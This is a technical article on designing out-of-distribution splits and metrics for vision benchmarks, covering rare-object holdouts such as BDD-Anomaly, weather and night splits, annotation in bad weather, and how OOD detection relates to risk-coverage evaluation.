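BDD-Anomaly is a benchmark of street photographs in which a model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or building. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues built it from 8,000 labelled images in the BDD100K driving dataset (*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, 2019). They chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the unusual objects and put every image containing one in the test set. The split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing.

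Each test image contains both unusual and ordinary pixels, so the detector has to find the unusual object within the scene instead of recognising a different street. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred real objects to ones pasted into photographs, because wrong lighting or orientation can reveal a pasted object's location.

BDD100K contains 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains. If the test images have similar proportions, about 70% of the objects are bicycles and 1% are trains, so the overall score barely depends on how well the detector finds trains. Separate scores for each class would show whether the detector works on all three classes.

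Splits also differ in whether they treat bicycles as rare. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) includes a variant that holds out only trains and motorcycles and treats bicycles as a known class. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports a version with 6,688 training and 361 test images, which probably also reflects a narrower definition of rare events. Scores from these versions are not comparable, even though the benchmark's name is nearly the same.

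*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a competing benchmark, leaves BDD-Anomaly out of its experiments partly because some labels wrongly mark ordinary objects as trains or bicycles. The held-out classes also appear in Cityscapes, another collection of street images. Most models for this task train on Cityscapes, so removing those classes from BDD-Anomaly's training set does not make them new to the models.

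### Recent collections of rare scenes

Newer driving datasets contain many more kinds of event, but most do not hold any kind out of training. Xu and colleagues divided 4,021 rare scenes into training, validation and test sets, so a model can train on roadworks and stray animals and then be tested on other examples of both. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave their sets similar mixes of event types and difficulty. These benchmarks measure performance on rare scenes, but not on kinds of event that were absent from training.

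| | Lambert and Hays, first version | Hendrycks and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Real change to lanes or crosswalks | Motorcycle, train or bicycle | Any of 11 categories of rare scene |
| Found by | Manual review | Existing labels | Automated search and manual review |
| Training and validation | 800 logs | 7,190 images | 2,516 scenes |
| Test | 200 logs | 810 images | 1,505 scenes |
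| Events in training | Artificial only | None | Yes |

A designer could create a holdout from the Waymo collection by removing one category, such as debris on the road, from the training and validation sets. Comparing a model trained with that category to one trained without it, on the same number of scenes, would show how much training on such events helps.

### Events that hide the scene and events that add an object

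A bus in front of the camera hides the cars behind it, and more training can't help a model see them. Annotators can't count them with certainty either, so the designer needs another source for the correct count, such as a second camera or the frames just before and after the bus passes. The definition of the event should state how much of the road is hidden.

An unfamiliar object, such as a motorcycle in BDD-Anomaly, usually leaves most of the scene visible, so annotators can outline it and the designer can score it separately from its surroundings. The rare event is defined by the type of object, so the designer has to remove every image containing a motorcycle from the training set, even if the motorcycle is small and far away.

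The same bus can be either kind of event, depending on what stays in the training set. If other buses remain, as they may in BigBus-Shift, what is new is mainly the hidden view. If the designer removes every bus, the vehicle is new too, and a detector may respond to its appearance without detecting that the road is hidden.

The two kinds can also look alike. A crosswalk may be missing from a camera image because the city removed it or because a truck is in the way. Lambert and Hays separate these cases with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the lidar detects a surface in front of the place where the map shows a crosswalk, they leave the crosswalk out of the model's map image so that its absence from the camera image isn't treated as a change.

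Some collections mix both kinds. Huang and colleagues' categories include animals on the road as well as fog and blocked views. A single average could combine good recognition of animals with poor performance in fog, so each needs its own score.

### Few events, and fewer separate episodes

The frames of a rare event often come from a few episodes, and common or long-lasting events dominate the average. In the later map-change release, about 82% of the changed test frames show only a change to lane markings, which can stretch along a road for hundreds of metres. Only 75 frames show a new crosswalk and no other change. The dataset has one frame every five metres, so a car passing a crosswalk is within 20 metres of it for about eight frames. If Lambert and Hays counted frames within that distance, the 75 frames may show only about nine crosswalks.

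Simulated driving tests can be just as small. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 53 rare events, with two runs of each. After training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings, one model had a collision rate of 11.1%. Adding recordings of rare events to its training lowered this to zero. But with no collisions in 53 independent events, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5%, at 95% confidence.

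The collision rates may be based on even fewer events. The published averages include 5.6%, 11.1% and 61.1%, which equal 1, 2 and 11 out of 18. None corresponds to a whole number of collisions in 53 events or 106 runs. If there were 18 events, the drop from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two events, and the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 15%.

### How rarity affects alarms

Designers usually make rare events far more common in the test set than in deployment, because otherwise there would be too few to measure. This does not change the expected AUROC or FPR@95, which do not depend on the ratio of events to ordinary frames, but it greatly changes the proportion of alarms that are correct.

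Suppose a detector passes 95% of ordinary frames and catches half of the events. This is close to the best result on BigBus-Shift, if de Mathelin and colleagues count ID images as positive. That split has about 17,000 ordinary images and 1,000 events:

| Events in 18,000 frames | Events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 850 | 37% |
| 18 | 9 | 899 | 1% |

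The detector is equally good in both rows. In general, if π is the share of frames that show the event, t the share of events caught and f the share of ordinary frames flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With 18 events in 18,000 frames, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.05% for half of the alarms to be right. At one frame per second, f = 5% means about 180 false alarms an hour. Many would probably come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so an operator might notice fewer separate alarms.

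The problem is severe for map changes. Lambert and Hays estimate that when a car enters a 30-metre square, the chance that a lane or crosswalk there has changed is 1 in 18,124. Their camera model recognised 67% of the visible changes and wrongly flagged 22% of the unchanged frames. In the test set, where about a third of the frames show a change, about 61% of its alarms would be correct. At the frequency on the road, about one alarm in 6,000 would be correct. This estimate is rough because it treats frames and squares as equivalent, and a practical system could reduce false alarms by waiting until several frames or cars show the same change.

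BDD-Anomaly shows the same effect within single images, where unusual objects fill only 0.83% of the pixels on average. The best method flags a pixel when the network's highest raw score across the known classes is low. Its AUROC is 92.6%, and it falsely flags 14.0% of ordinary pixels when it catches 95% of the unusual ones. By the formula, only about 5% of flagged pixels would be on unusual objects. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of correct alarms across thresholds, as 5.4%, compared with roughly 0.8% for guessing.

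A designer can still use a test set with many events to measure t and f, and then apply the formula with the event's natural frequency. This requires an estimate of that frequency from unselected recordings, and many ordinary frames. At f = 0.05%, a test set with 17,000 ordinary frames would produce only eight or nine false alarms, too few to estimate f precisely, especially if several come from the same minute.

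## How is a split made by holding out weather or hours of the day?

Unlike a split by camera, a split by weather or time has no obvious boundary, because rain and darkness usually arrive gradually, so the designer has to decide where ordinary conditions end. The designer can set that cutoff by time or date, by a weather label, or by a measurement of how much the images have degraded.

Suppose a street camera records a summer afternoon with a spell of rain. The clock rule makes every image after 2 pm out-of-distribution (OOD), and the label rule makes every rainy image OOD. For the severity rule, the designer measures the sharpness of a fixed edge in the picture, such as a kerb, as a percentage of its sharpness that morning. Images with at least 90% sharpness count as in-distribution (ID), those with at most 60% count as OOD, and the designer discards the rest.

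| Time | Scene | Sharpness | Clock | Label | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 pm | Dry and bright | 100% | ID | ID | ID |
| 2–3 pm | Dry, more cloud | 98% | OOD | ID | ID |
| 3–4 pm | Drizzle, dry lens | 94% | OOD | OOD | ID |
| 4–5 pm | Rain, first drops on the lens | 75% | OOD | OOD | Discarded |
| 5–6 pm | Heavy rain, many drops on the lens | 45% | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| 6–7 pm | Dry again, lens still wet | 55% | OOD | ID | OOD |

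The rules agree on only two of the six hours. The clock rule wrongly puts an ordinary dry hour in the OOD set, as in Weather-Shift. The label rule wrongly puts badly blurred images from after 6 pm in the ID set because the rain has stopped.

### Splitting by clock or date

A split by time needs no annotation, and anyone with the time stamps can reproduce it. ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)* describes a suitable set of recordings, with 1,689 two-minute clips from 188 days between May 2020 and April 2021, filmed by a fixed thermal camera overlooking the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. In one track of a competition, entrants trained an object detector on a single day and ChaLearn (2022) tested it across time. The organisers chose the coldest day because objects vary least in thermal appearance in the cold. (They give the date as 13 February 2020, before the recordings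 began, so the year was probably 2021.) ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022) describes another track that used all of February for training.

However, a new date does not guarantee new conditions. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) trained a model on ships' tracking signals from January and tested it on every later month. Compared with a model retrained each month, it was at most 0.15 percentage points less accurate in any month and at most 0.08 points less accurate on average. The retrained model was wrong 0.25% of the time, so an average loss of 0.08 points could mean about a third more errors. The gap was largest from June to September and had closed or nearly closed by December, which suggests that the season mattered more than the time since training.

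The hour is also a poor guide to daylight if the recordings span several months. CityCam's evening hour, from 6 to 7 pm, is mostly dark in late February and light in early July. To hold out night, a designer can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and place. For example, images taken with the sun above the horizon could be ID, those taken with it more than 6 degrees below the horizon could be OOD, and the twilight images in between could be left out.

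### Splitting by weather label

Labels let the designer collect rain from many days instead of one, but their categories are often coarse. According to Weights & Biases' *The Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD110K) Dataset*, BDD100K has separate labels for weather and time of day, including "dawn/dusk" and "undefined". *CLOVER* (Lee, Adkins and Biswas, 2024) gives each whole recording from a campus robot one of four labels: sunny, cloudy, dark or rainy. A rainy night must therefore be labelled either dark or rainy, and the labels don't show a brief shower in a sunny recording.

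More detailed labels solve some of these problems. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) introduces a set of 503,875 images, each labelled by majority vote among three people. The labels give the type of weather, its intensity (low, medium or high) and, separately, whether there was water on the windshield. With a windshield label, the designer could move the blurred images taken after 6 pm out of the ID set. But the images come from only 227 videos, about 2,200 per video, so the set contains far fewer separate spells of weather than images.

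### Splitting by measured severity

Weather instruments give the designer measured values instead of categories. *LTDv2* (2025), a later release of the Aalborg recordings, has more than a million frames from nine months and gives the temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip. But these instruments don't measure how the weather affects the image. For example, a rain gauge cannot detect drops left on the lens after a shower.

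For fog, a fixed camera can serve as its own instrument in daylight. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses Koschmieder's law to add fog to images. The same law describes how the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls with distance:

C = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast without fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Suppose a dark sign 100 metres away has a contrast of 0.8 on a clear day and 0.3 today. Then β = ln(0.8/0.3)/100, or about 0.0098 per metre. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of C₀, it is 3.0/β, or about 300 metres.

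This puts real fog on the same scale as simulated fog. *CD-Buffer* (2026), for instance, tests object detectors in simulated fog with visibilities of 50, 75 and 150 metres. A designer using real recordings cannot choose the fog's density, but can sort the images into similar visibility ranges.

Some measures of image quality follow severity less closely. *DRIVE-C* (2026) adds artificial damage to driving videos at five levels and trains a model to predict an overall health score. For snow, blur, compression and sensor noise, the predicted score did not fall steadily as the damage increased. For sensor noise, the correlation between the predicted and true scores was slightly negative (−0.16). A designer should therefore check a severity measure on images of known severity before using it to split a dataset.

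The measure used to define the OOD set should also be independent of the methods under test. If that measure is blur, a detector that responds to blur will score well almost by definition.

### When to discard a transition period

A single threshold at 60% sharpness puts two nearly identical images, at 59% and 61%, into different sets. The measurement also fluctuates, for instance when spray from a lorry briefly hides the kerb, so neighbouring frames may alternate between ID and OOD. Averaging the measurement over a few minutes and leaving a gap between two thresholds reduce both problems.

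It makes sense to discard images that fall between dry weather and heavy rain if the aim is to compare those two conditions. If the aim is to find out when a model begins to fail, these images are the most useful in the recording. The designer can keep them as a separate test set and plot the model's error against the severity of the rain. In both cases they should stay out of training, like the frames just before and after a rare event.

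The severity rule alone is not enough to support a claim about rain, because it lets drizzle into the training set. The designer could require ID images to be dry and sharp, and OOD images to be rainy and blurred. In the example, this leaves two hours of ID data and one hour of OOD data, and discards the other three. The comparison is cleaner, but losing data is a serious drawback when recordings of bad weather are scarce. The designer should also set the thresholds before testing any model, to avoid choosing ones that favour a particular method.

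### Overcast, sunny and night videos in ROAD

*ROAD* (2021) presents a dataset of 22 driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long and with one condition label. The test set contains four videos: one sunny, one overcast, one with snow and one at night. The other 18 are seven sunny, seven overcast, three night and one snow video. Three alternative splits each divide these 18 into 15 for training and three for validation.

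The table gives one network's mean average precision, in percent, on two tasks. "Agents" are road users and traffic lights. An "event" combines an agent with what it is doing and where, such as a pedestrian crossing from the left.

| Validation videos | Same condition in training | Agents, validation | Agents, test | Events, validation | Events, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 overcast | 4 videos | 44.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
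| 3 night | None | 17.2 | 40.9 | 6.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 sunny | 4 videos | 35.3 | 42.6 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

Only the night split removes a condition from training entirely. The other two splits test new videos from familiar conditions, so they are closer to an in-distribution test. There is no snow split because only one snow video was available outside the test set. A 2021 competition used the sunny split, so it did not test an unseen condition.

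The night split has by far the lowest validation scores. Part of the drop may occur because night is harder for any model, even one trained on it. A designer could estimate this part by training on two of the three night videos and testing on the third, repeating this until each video has been the test video once.

*ROAD* interprets the fairly stable test scores as a sign of some robustness to weather. But only one of the four test videos was recorded at night, so the average can hide poor performance at night. A model that scored 48 on each of the three daytime videos and 17 on the night video would average about 40, close to the night split's actual 40.9. This calculation is rough because average precision over a whole set is not exactly the average over its videos. In the night split, the model also trains on all 14 sunny and overcast videos, compared with only 11 in the other splits,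 which may help it on the daytime test videos.

The test scores also vary in a way that weather doesn't easily explain. The model without any night training scored 6.9 points higher on agents than the model from the overcast split, which had three night videos. This may be due to chance differences between training runs, or the choice of daytime videos may matter more than whether the model trained on night videos.

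The three night videos contain 79,119 boxes around agents, but these boxes track only 761 agents. For a claim about night driving in general, the sample size is at most three, the number of videos. If scores for single videos had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups of three would be about ±11 points. The 18-point difference between night and sunny validation videos would then be larger than chance normally produces, but the 9-point difference between overcast and sunny would not. With a standard deviation above 8 points, even the night result would be inconclusive, so scores for each video are needed to tell which case applies.

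The labels are also fairly broad. Khan (2023) mentions in *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* that the car recorded some videos in rain. Since none of the four labels is "rain", at least one group probably mixes wet and dry roads.

### Clear weather against heavy weather in three datasets

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) creates weather splits from three driving datasets: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. Clear weather is in-distribution, and dense fog, heavy snow or heavy rain is out-of-distribution. The paper uses the splits to test a small network that runs alongside an object detector and warns of degraded images. This network learns to give similar features to images with the same kind of degradation, whatever the images show. Its warning score is the distance between a new image's features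 and the average features of clean images.

The researchers used the datasets' weather labels and then removed ambiguous images by hand. In BDD100K, the "rainy" label includes scenes where the only sign of rain is a wet road, so they kept only images with visible streaks, reduced visibility or effects on the windshield. They treated rain in Seeing Through Fog similarly. From DSERT-RoLL they took only the heavy categories and left out light fog, snow and rain.

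The table gives the AUROC with and without artificial weather in the monitor's training data:

| Dataset | OOD condition | Without artificial weather | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
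| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |

Adding artificial weather to the training data helped the monitor on every split, and it helped most with rain in the two datasets with several weather conditions. With this training, the monitor separated heavy snow from clear weather almost perfectly in DSERT-RoLL but much less well in Seeing Through Fog. A result for "snow" therefore depends on the cameras, the scenes and what each dataset counts as heavy.

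Here, "ID" refers to driving images taken in clear weather, even though they may not resemble the training data. Becker and colleagues trained the monitor mainly on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The splits test whether the monitor separates bad weather from good, but they don't measure how much worse a model trained in one kind of weather performs in another.

Removing ambiguous images makes the labels more reliable but the test less realistic, because a car on the road also encounters drizzle and wet asphalt, and its monitor has to score those images too. Images of weak rain tend to lower the AUROC, as the dry hours do in Weather-Shift.

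If a monitor scores 60% on weak rain and 95% on heavy rain, and half of the rainy images show weak rain, its overall score is 77.5%. Removing those images raises the score to 95% without changing the monitor. The selection may also favour this kind of monitor, because people kept the images with visible degradation, which it learns to detect.

Becker and colleagues describe their selection as conservative, which is reasonable for a first test of whether a monitor responds to real weather. Keeping the removed images as a second OOD set and publishing both scores would be more informative. A low score on weak rain would not always be a fault, since a detector may work well on a wet road.

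### What else changes with the weather and the hour?

*FogDrive* notes that real fog comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content, and usually without a matching clear image. Traffic volume follows the working day, so a split between noon and evening also changes the number of vehicles. Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, note that far fewer pedestrians appear at night. A split between day and night therefore introduces a label shift as well as a change in brightness, and the label shift can alter a score even if the model recognises each pedestrian equally well.

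Night also changes how vehicles look. Headlights cause glare in the image and reflect off wet roads, and a distant car may appear only as two bright dots. Many cameras automatically use a longer exposure in the dark, which blurs moving vehicles. Snow usually comes with bare trees and a low winter sun, so holding out snow also partly holds out winter.

Sometimes the recording setup changes along with the weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, recorded Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow, darkness and clear daylight. They mounted the camera in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow, presumably to protect it. As a result, the camera records through glass, with its reflections and drops, only in bad weather.

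Training on one dataset and testing on another adds even more differences. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains object detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tests them on the bad-weather images from ACDC, so the roads change from American to Swiss and the cameras change along with the weather. A drop in performance cannot be attributed to weather alone unless the models also do well on clear images from ACDC.

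A careless split can hold out night by accident. *DRIVE-C* puts the first five of its ten driving scenes in the development set and the last five in the test set. As a result, all three night scenes are in the test set, while the freeway and car-park scenes are in the development set. The dataset's documentation mentions this, but someone who read only the scores could mistake the effect of night for overfitting.

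A recent test set made up only of snowy images shows how strongly such differences can affect a result. Xia, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCVL*, study models that find the position and direction of a street-level photograph on an aerial image. Their snow set contains 3,015 pairs of images. The other test set in this table comes from places that do not overlap with the training data:

| Test set | Average position error | Average direction error |
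|---|---|---|
| New places | 6.7 m | 11.5° |
| Snow | 7.8 m | 5.1° |

The model judged direction better in snow, which is surprising if snow makes the task harder. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because most snowy images come from highways, where the camera nearly always points along the road. Ordinary images from the same highways would make a better comparison.

The training set also contains winter scenes, so the snow test is not a weather holdout. Xia and colleagues included these scenes because winter images are easy to collect and a practical system would train on them. Their snow score estimates performance in a difficult condition covered in training, and cannot show how a model trained without snow would perform.

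Researchers can vary some of these factors one at a time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) does this for driving and finds that switching between day and night tends to make other changes more harmful.

### Following the real order of recording

A split with one ID set and one OOD set treats a gradual change as two separate conditions. Verwimp and colleagues instead keep recordings from cars in Chinese cities in their original order. The training stream covers three days and three nights and contains 22,249 objects, such as cars and pedestrians, cropped from 3,841 images. Daylight fades slowly, but the car moves from highway to city streets quite suddenly, and the weather can change quickly at any time.

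The model learns from the stream as it arrives. At each switch between day and night, the researchers test it on images from other days and nights. They then average the accuracy over all classes and test times:

score = (1 / (T · C)) Σₜ Σ_c A(t, c),

where A(t, c) is the accuracy on class c at test time t, T is the number of tests and C is the number of classes. Suppose the accuracy on cars is 90% at both of two tests, while the accuracy on pedestrians falls from 60% to 20%. The class average falls from 75% to 55%, and the score is 65%. If 95% of the objects were cars, ordinary accuracy would fall only from 88.5% to 86.5% and hide most of the problem.

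A network that kept training on only the newest images scored 36.8%. It forgot what it had learned earlier, so its accuracy rose and fell with the objects and light in the recent images. Storing 1,000 old examples and mixing them into later training raised the score to 53.5%, and the best entry in a competition reached 68.6%.

These scores describe a model that continues to learn. Most traffic counters use models that are not retrained after installation. To test such a model, a designer can train it once and plot its error for each later hour or week, as the Aalborg recordings allow. The error need not rise steadily. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes gradual, sudden and recurring changes. A model trained in winter may get worse until summer and then recover, so a single test after six months would exaggerate its decline over a full year.

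Comparing an ordered stream with a shuffled one helps show whether the order matters. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses recordings of insects from an optical sensor whose signals vary with temperature. It arranges the recordings into several streams by measured temperature, including one in which the temperature changes step by step. Another stream contains all the recordings in random order, so the mix of temperatures stays the same throughout. If a method's accuracy falls over time in the ordered stream but not in the shuffled one, the changing temperature is the likely cause. Unlike the driving stream, these streams follow an order that the designers chose.

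### How can designers get reliable labels in bad weather?

Annotators make more mistakes as visibility falls, so part of a model's measured error may come from wrong labels. About 13% of BDD100K's 10,000 images with pixel-level labels show bad conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues report severe errors in the labels for these images and attribute them to annotators using the same procedure as for clear images.

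Leaving out everything that is hard to see avoids wrong labels but also makes the test easier. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recovered many of the missing labels with a matched image of the same place:

1. They drove each route in bad weather and again in clear daylight, and matched the images by GPS position.
2. An annotator labelled the bad-weather image by itself and left uncertain pixels blank.
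3. The annotator then consulted the clear image and the bad-weather video, filled in blanks and corrected mistakes.
4. Pixels whose label changed between the two stages formed a mask of regions that were hard to recognise.

Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image for 4,006 images. The mask lets a designer score a model separately on the visible and obscured parts of an image. Some bias remains because pixels that were still unclear after the second stage do not count towards the score. The team kept only periods of intense bad weather, so the dataset cannot be used to test how models perform in drizzle.

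A clear image from another day helps annotators label roads and buildings but not cars, which have moved. For moving objects, they have to rely on neighbouring video frames. Lee and colleagues label only objects that stay in place, such as trees and traffic signs. They use lidar to locate each object on a shared map, then project its position into images from every visit, so annotators do not have to find a tree in a dark photograph. This produced more than a million views of 557 objects.

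A vehicle counter needs a measurement from the same moment. Radar works well in fog, and a thermal camera can detect warm vehicles in the dark. Lidar is less suitable for dense fog, which also weakens its signal. Magnetic sensors in the road at both ends of the visible stretch can also give the number of vehicles in view, which is the number that have entered minus the number that have left. Small errors accumulate, however. If 600 vehicles pass in an hour and the exit sensor misses 1% of them, the count will be six too high by the end of the hour, unless the system resets it whenever the road is empty.

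The designer should first compare the second sensor with human counts in clear weather, when both should be accurate. Having several people count the same images independently also helps. Plotting how much their counts differ against weather severity would show where human counts become too unreliable to use as the correct answer.

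## Should a model be right on the held-out data, or signal that it is unsure?

A designer can judge a model on held-out recordings by two standards. One is generalisation, which means the model should do as well on the OOD images as on the ID images. The other is detection, where the model should be more uncertain on the OOD images so that a person can check those images.

De Mathelin and colleagues remark that users may want a warning when a bus or rain hides the road, but accurate vehicle counts when the images come from a new camera. Yet the AUROC used for all three CityCam splits measures only whether a model is more uncertain on OOD images than on in-distribution ones, not whether its counts are right.

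### How the standards conflict

Suppose a model counts vehicles as accurately at a new junction as at the old ones, and its uncertainty matches its errors everywhere. If the new junction has the same mix of easy and hard images, the uncertainty scores will be about the same there, so the AUROC for detecting new-junction images from those scores will be about 50%. A model that miscounts more at the new junction, and is rightly less certain there, gets a higher AUROC. Improving the counts can therefore lower the AUROC.

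On Camera-Shift, the conflict was milder. The models' NLL was much worse at new cameras, so on average they should have been more uncertain there. The conflict will grow as counting models improve.

A detector can also score well on held-out cameras without any information about the counts. For example, it could store an average image of each training street and use the difference between a new image and the closest stored one as its uncertainty score. A fixed camera always shows the same buildings and road markings, so nearly every image from a new camera would get a higher score than nearly every image from a familiar one. But among the new camera's images, the score would have little to do with which counts are wrong.

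Training a classifier to detect new classes can make it generalise worse. In outlier exposure, developers show a classifier extra images from outside its classes and train it to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues tried this with a small network and the CIFAR-10 photographs. It helped the network detect most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. They also point out that developers design networks to ignore changes that don't affect the answer, so the predictions are a poor way to detect those changes.

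Li and colleagues also object to ensembles. Networks disagree when the training data leave their weights uncertain, and this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though images from elsewhere remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment, more ID data made detection worse. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that even with unlimited training data, many networks fit equally well and still disagree on other inputs, and they designed MaxWEnt to find this disagreement. The two positions are compatible. Li and colleagues varied only the last layer of a network, which probably leaves less room for disagreement than varying several layers.

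Developers can avoid the conflict in training by using a separate monitor. Becker and colleagues note that learning to find objects makes a network less sensitive to image quality, while their monitor has to be more sensitive to it, so they left the object detector unchanged in their main experiments. Developers still have to decide how to score the monitor.

### Changing what counts as out-of-distribution

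Some benchmarks count only new classes as OOD, so that they don't penalise generalisation. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced this rule and found that leading detectors did much worse under it, because they had relied too heavily on changes in conditions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) also found that all the detectors it tested reacted to such changes. When *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applied the rule, its new method performed about as well as similar ones, and an existing method called ASH did best.

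A rule that treats only new classes as OOD does not suit a vehicle counter. Counting has no new classes, so every image would be ID, even one taken through a lens covered in water. Justified uncertainty about that image would then count as a false alarm. *ImageNet-OOD* also describes failure detection, in which a familiar class under new conditions counts as ID only if the model classifies it correctly. Because this definition depends on the model's errors, it also works for counting.

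### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its uncertainty u(x) is at or below a threshold t, and leaves the other images to a person. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the error rate among them:

coverage(t) = (number of images with u(x) ≤ t) / (number of all images)

risk(t) = (number of those answers that are wrong) / (number of images with u(x) ≤ t)

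The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so a lower AURC is better.

Suppose a model counts the vehicles in ten images, six from familiar cameras and four from a new one. A count is wrong if it is off by more than one vehicle. The model gets one familiar image and one new image wrong, so three of the four OOD images are correct. The table compares two uncertainty scores for these same counts. Each row adds the next most certain image:

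| Images answered | Added by score A | Risk | Added by score B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar, right | 0% | Familiar, right | 0% |
| 2 | Familiar, right | 0% | New, right | 0% |
| 3 | Familiar, wrong | 33.3% | Familiar, right | 0% |
| 4 | Familiar, right | 25% | Familiar, right | 0% |
| 5 | Familiar, right | 20% | New, right | 0% |
| 6 | Familiar, right | 16.7% | Familiar, right | 0% |
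| 7 | New, right | 14.3% | Familiar, right | 0% |
| 8 | New, right | 12.5% | New, right | 0% |
| 9 | New, wrong | 22.2% | Familiar, wrong | 11.1% |
| 10 | New, right | 20% | New, wrong | 20% |

Score A separates the cameras perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. Score B ranks only 15 of the 24 pairs of new and familiar images in the order OOD detection requires, so its AUROC is 62.5%. Its AUROC is lower because it assigns high confidence to new images that the model counted correctly.

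But score B is far more useful. If the system answers eight images and a person checks the other two, 12.5% of the system's answers are wrong with score A and none with score B. The AURC is 16.4% for A and 3.1% for B, the lowest possible with two errors in ten images. Ranking the images at random would give 20% on average.

For vehicle counts, a designer can also use the average error in vehicles as the risk, which avoids choosing a tolerance. It helps to draw one curve for new cameras alone and another for the mix of cameras expected in use. A score that only separates familiar streets from new ones may look useful on the mix if new cameras have more errors, but its curve will be nearly flat on new cameras alone.

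*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well its uncertainty identifies them. A metric that measures only how well uncertainty identifies errors can favor a worse model. If a new training method adds mistakes that are easy to detect, the model's score on that metric will improve even though it makes more mistakes.

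### What happens on real shifts?

Jaeger and colleagues compared uncertainty scores on several datasets, including the camera traps and hospital tissue images from WILDS. These are some of the AURCs for standard image networks, in percent:

| Uncertainty score | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
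| Same, averaged over 50 random variants of the network | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| Highest raw score | 9.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 21.8 |

ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, and Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain. Neither did better at new cameras than using the highest class probability. Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that consistently beat this score across all their datasets. Deep Gamblers had the lowest (best) AURC of the five at familiar hospitals but the highest at the new one, so an in-distribution test alone can lead a designer to choose the wrong score.

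With another type of network, they also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and so roughly how unfamiliar the image is. At new cameras it did worse than the highest class probability, with an AURC of 17.0% compared with 7.1%. It did best on several datasets of entirely new classes, where no class the model could predict was correct.

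Numerical precision can matter as much as the choice of method. Storing the camera-trap network's outputs with 16 bits instead of 64 raised its AURC on familiar cameras from 6.9% to 8.2%. The lower precision rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, so the score could no longer rank them.

Even a perfect OOD detector would be a flawed error detector. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image, using 27 OOD datasets and two networks. Because it accepts every ID image, it misses every error on those images. When the OOD images showed new classes, it missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the cases. When they showed familiar classes with added blur or brightness, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

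In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a network classifies 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 80.4% after moderate brightening. In a test with equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened image and catch about 76% of the errors, but the network would have classified four out of five of the rejected images correctly. They also compared six real monitors and found that the best ones for detecting OOD images were not always the best for detecting errors.

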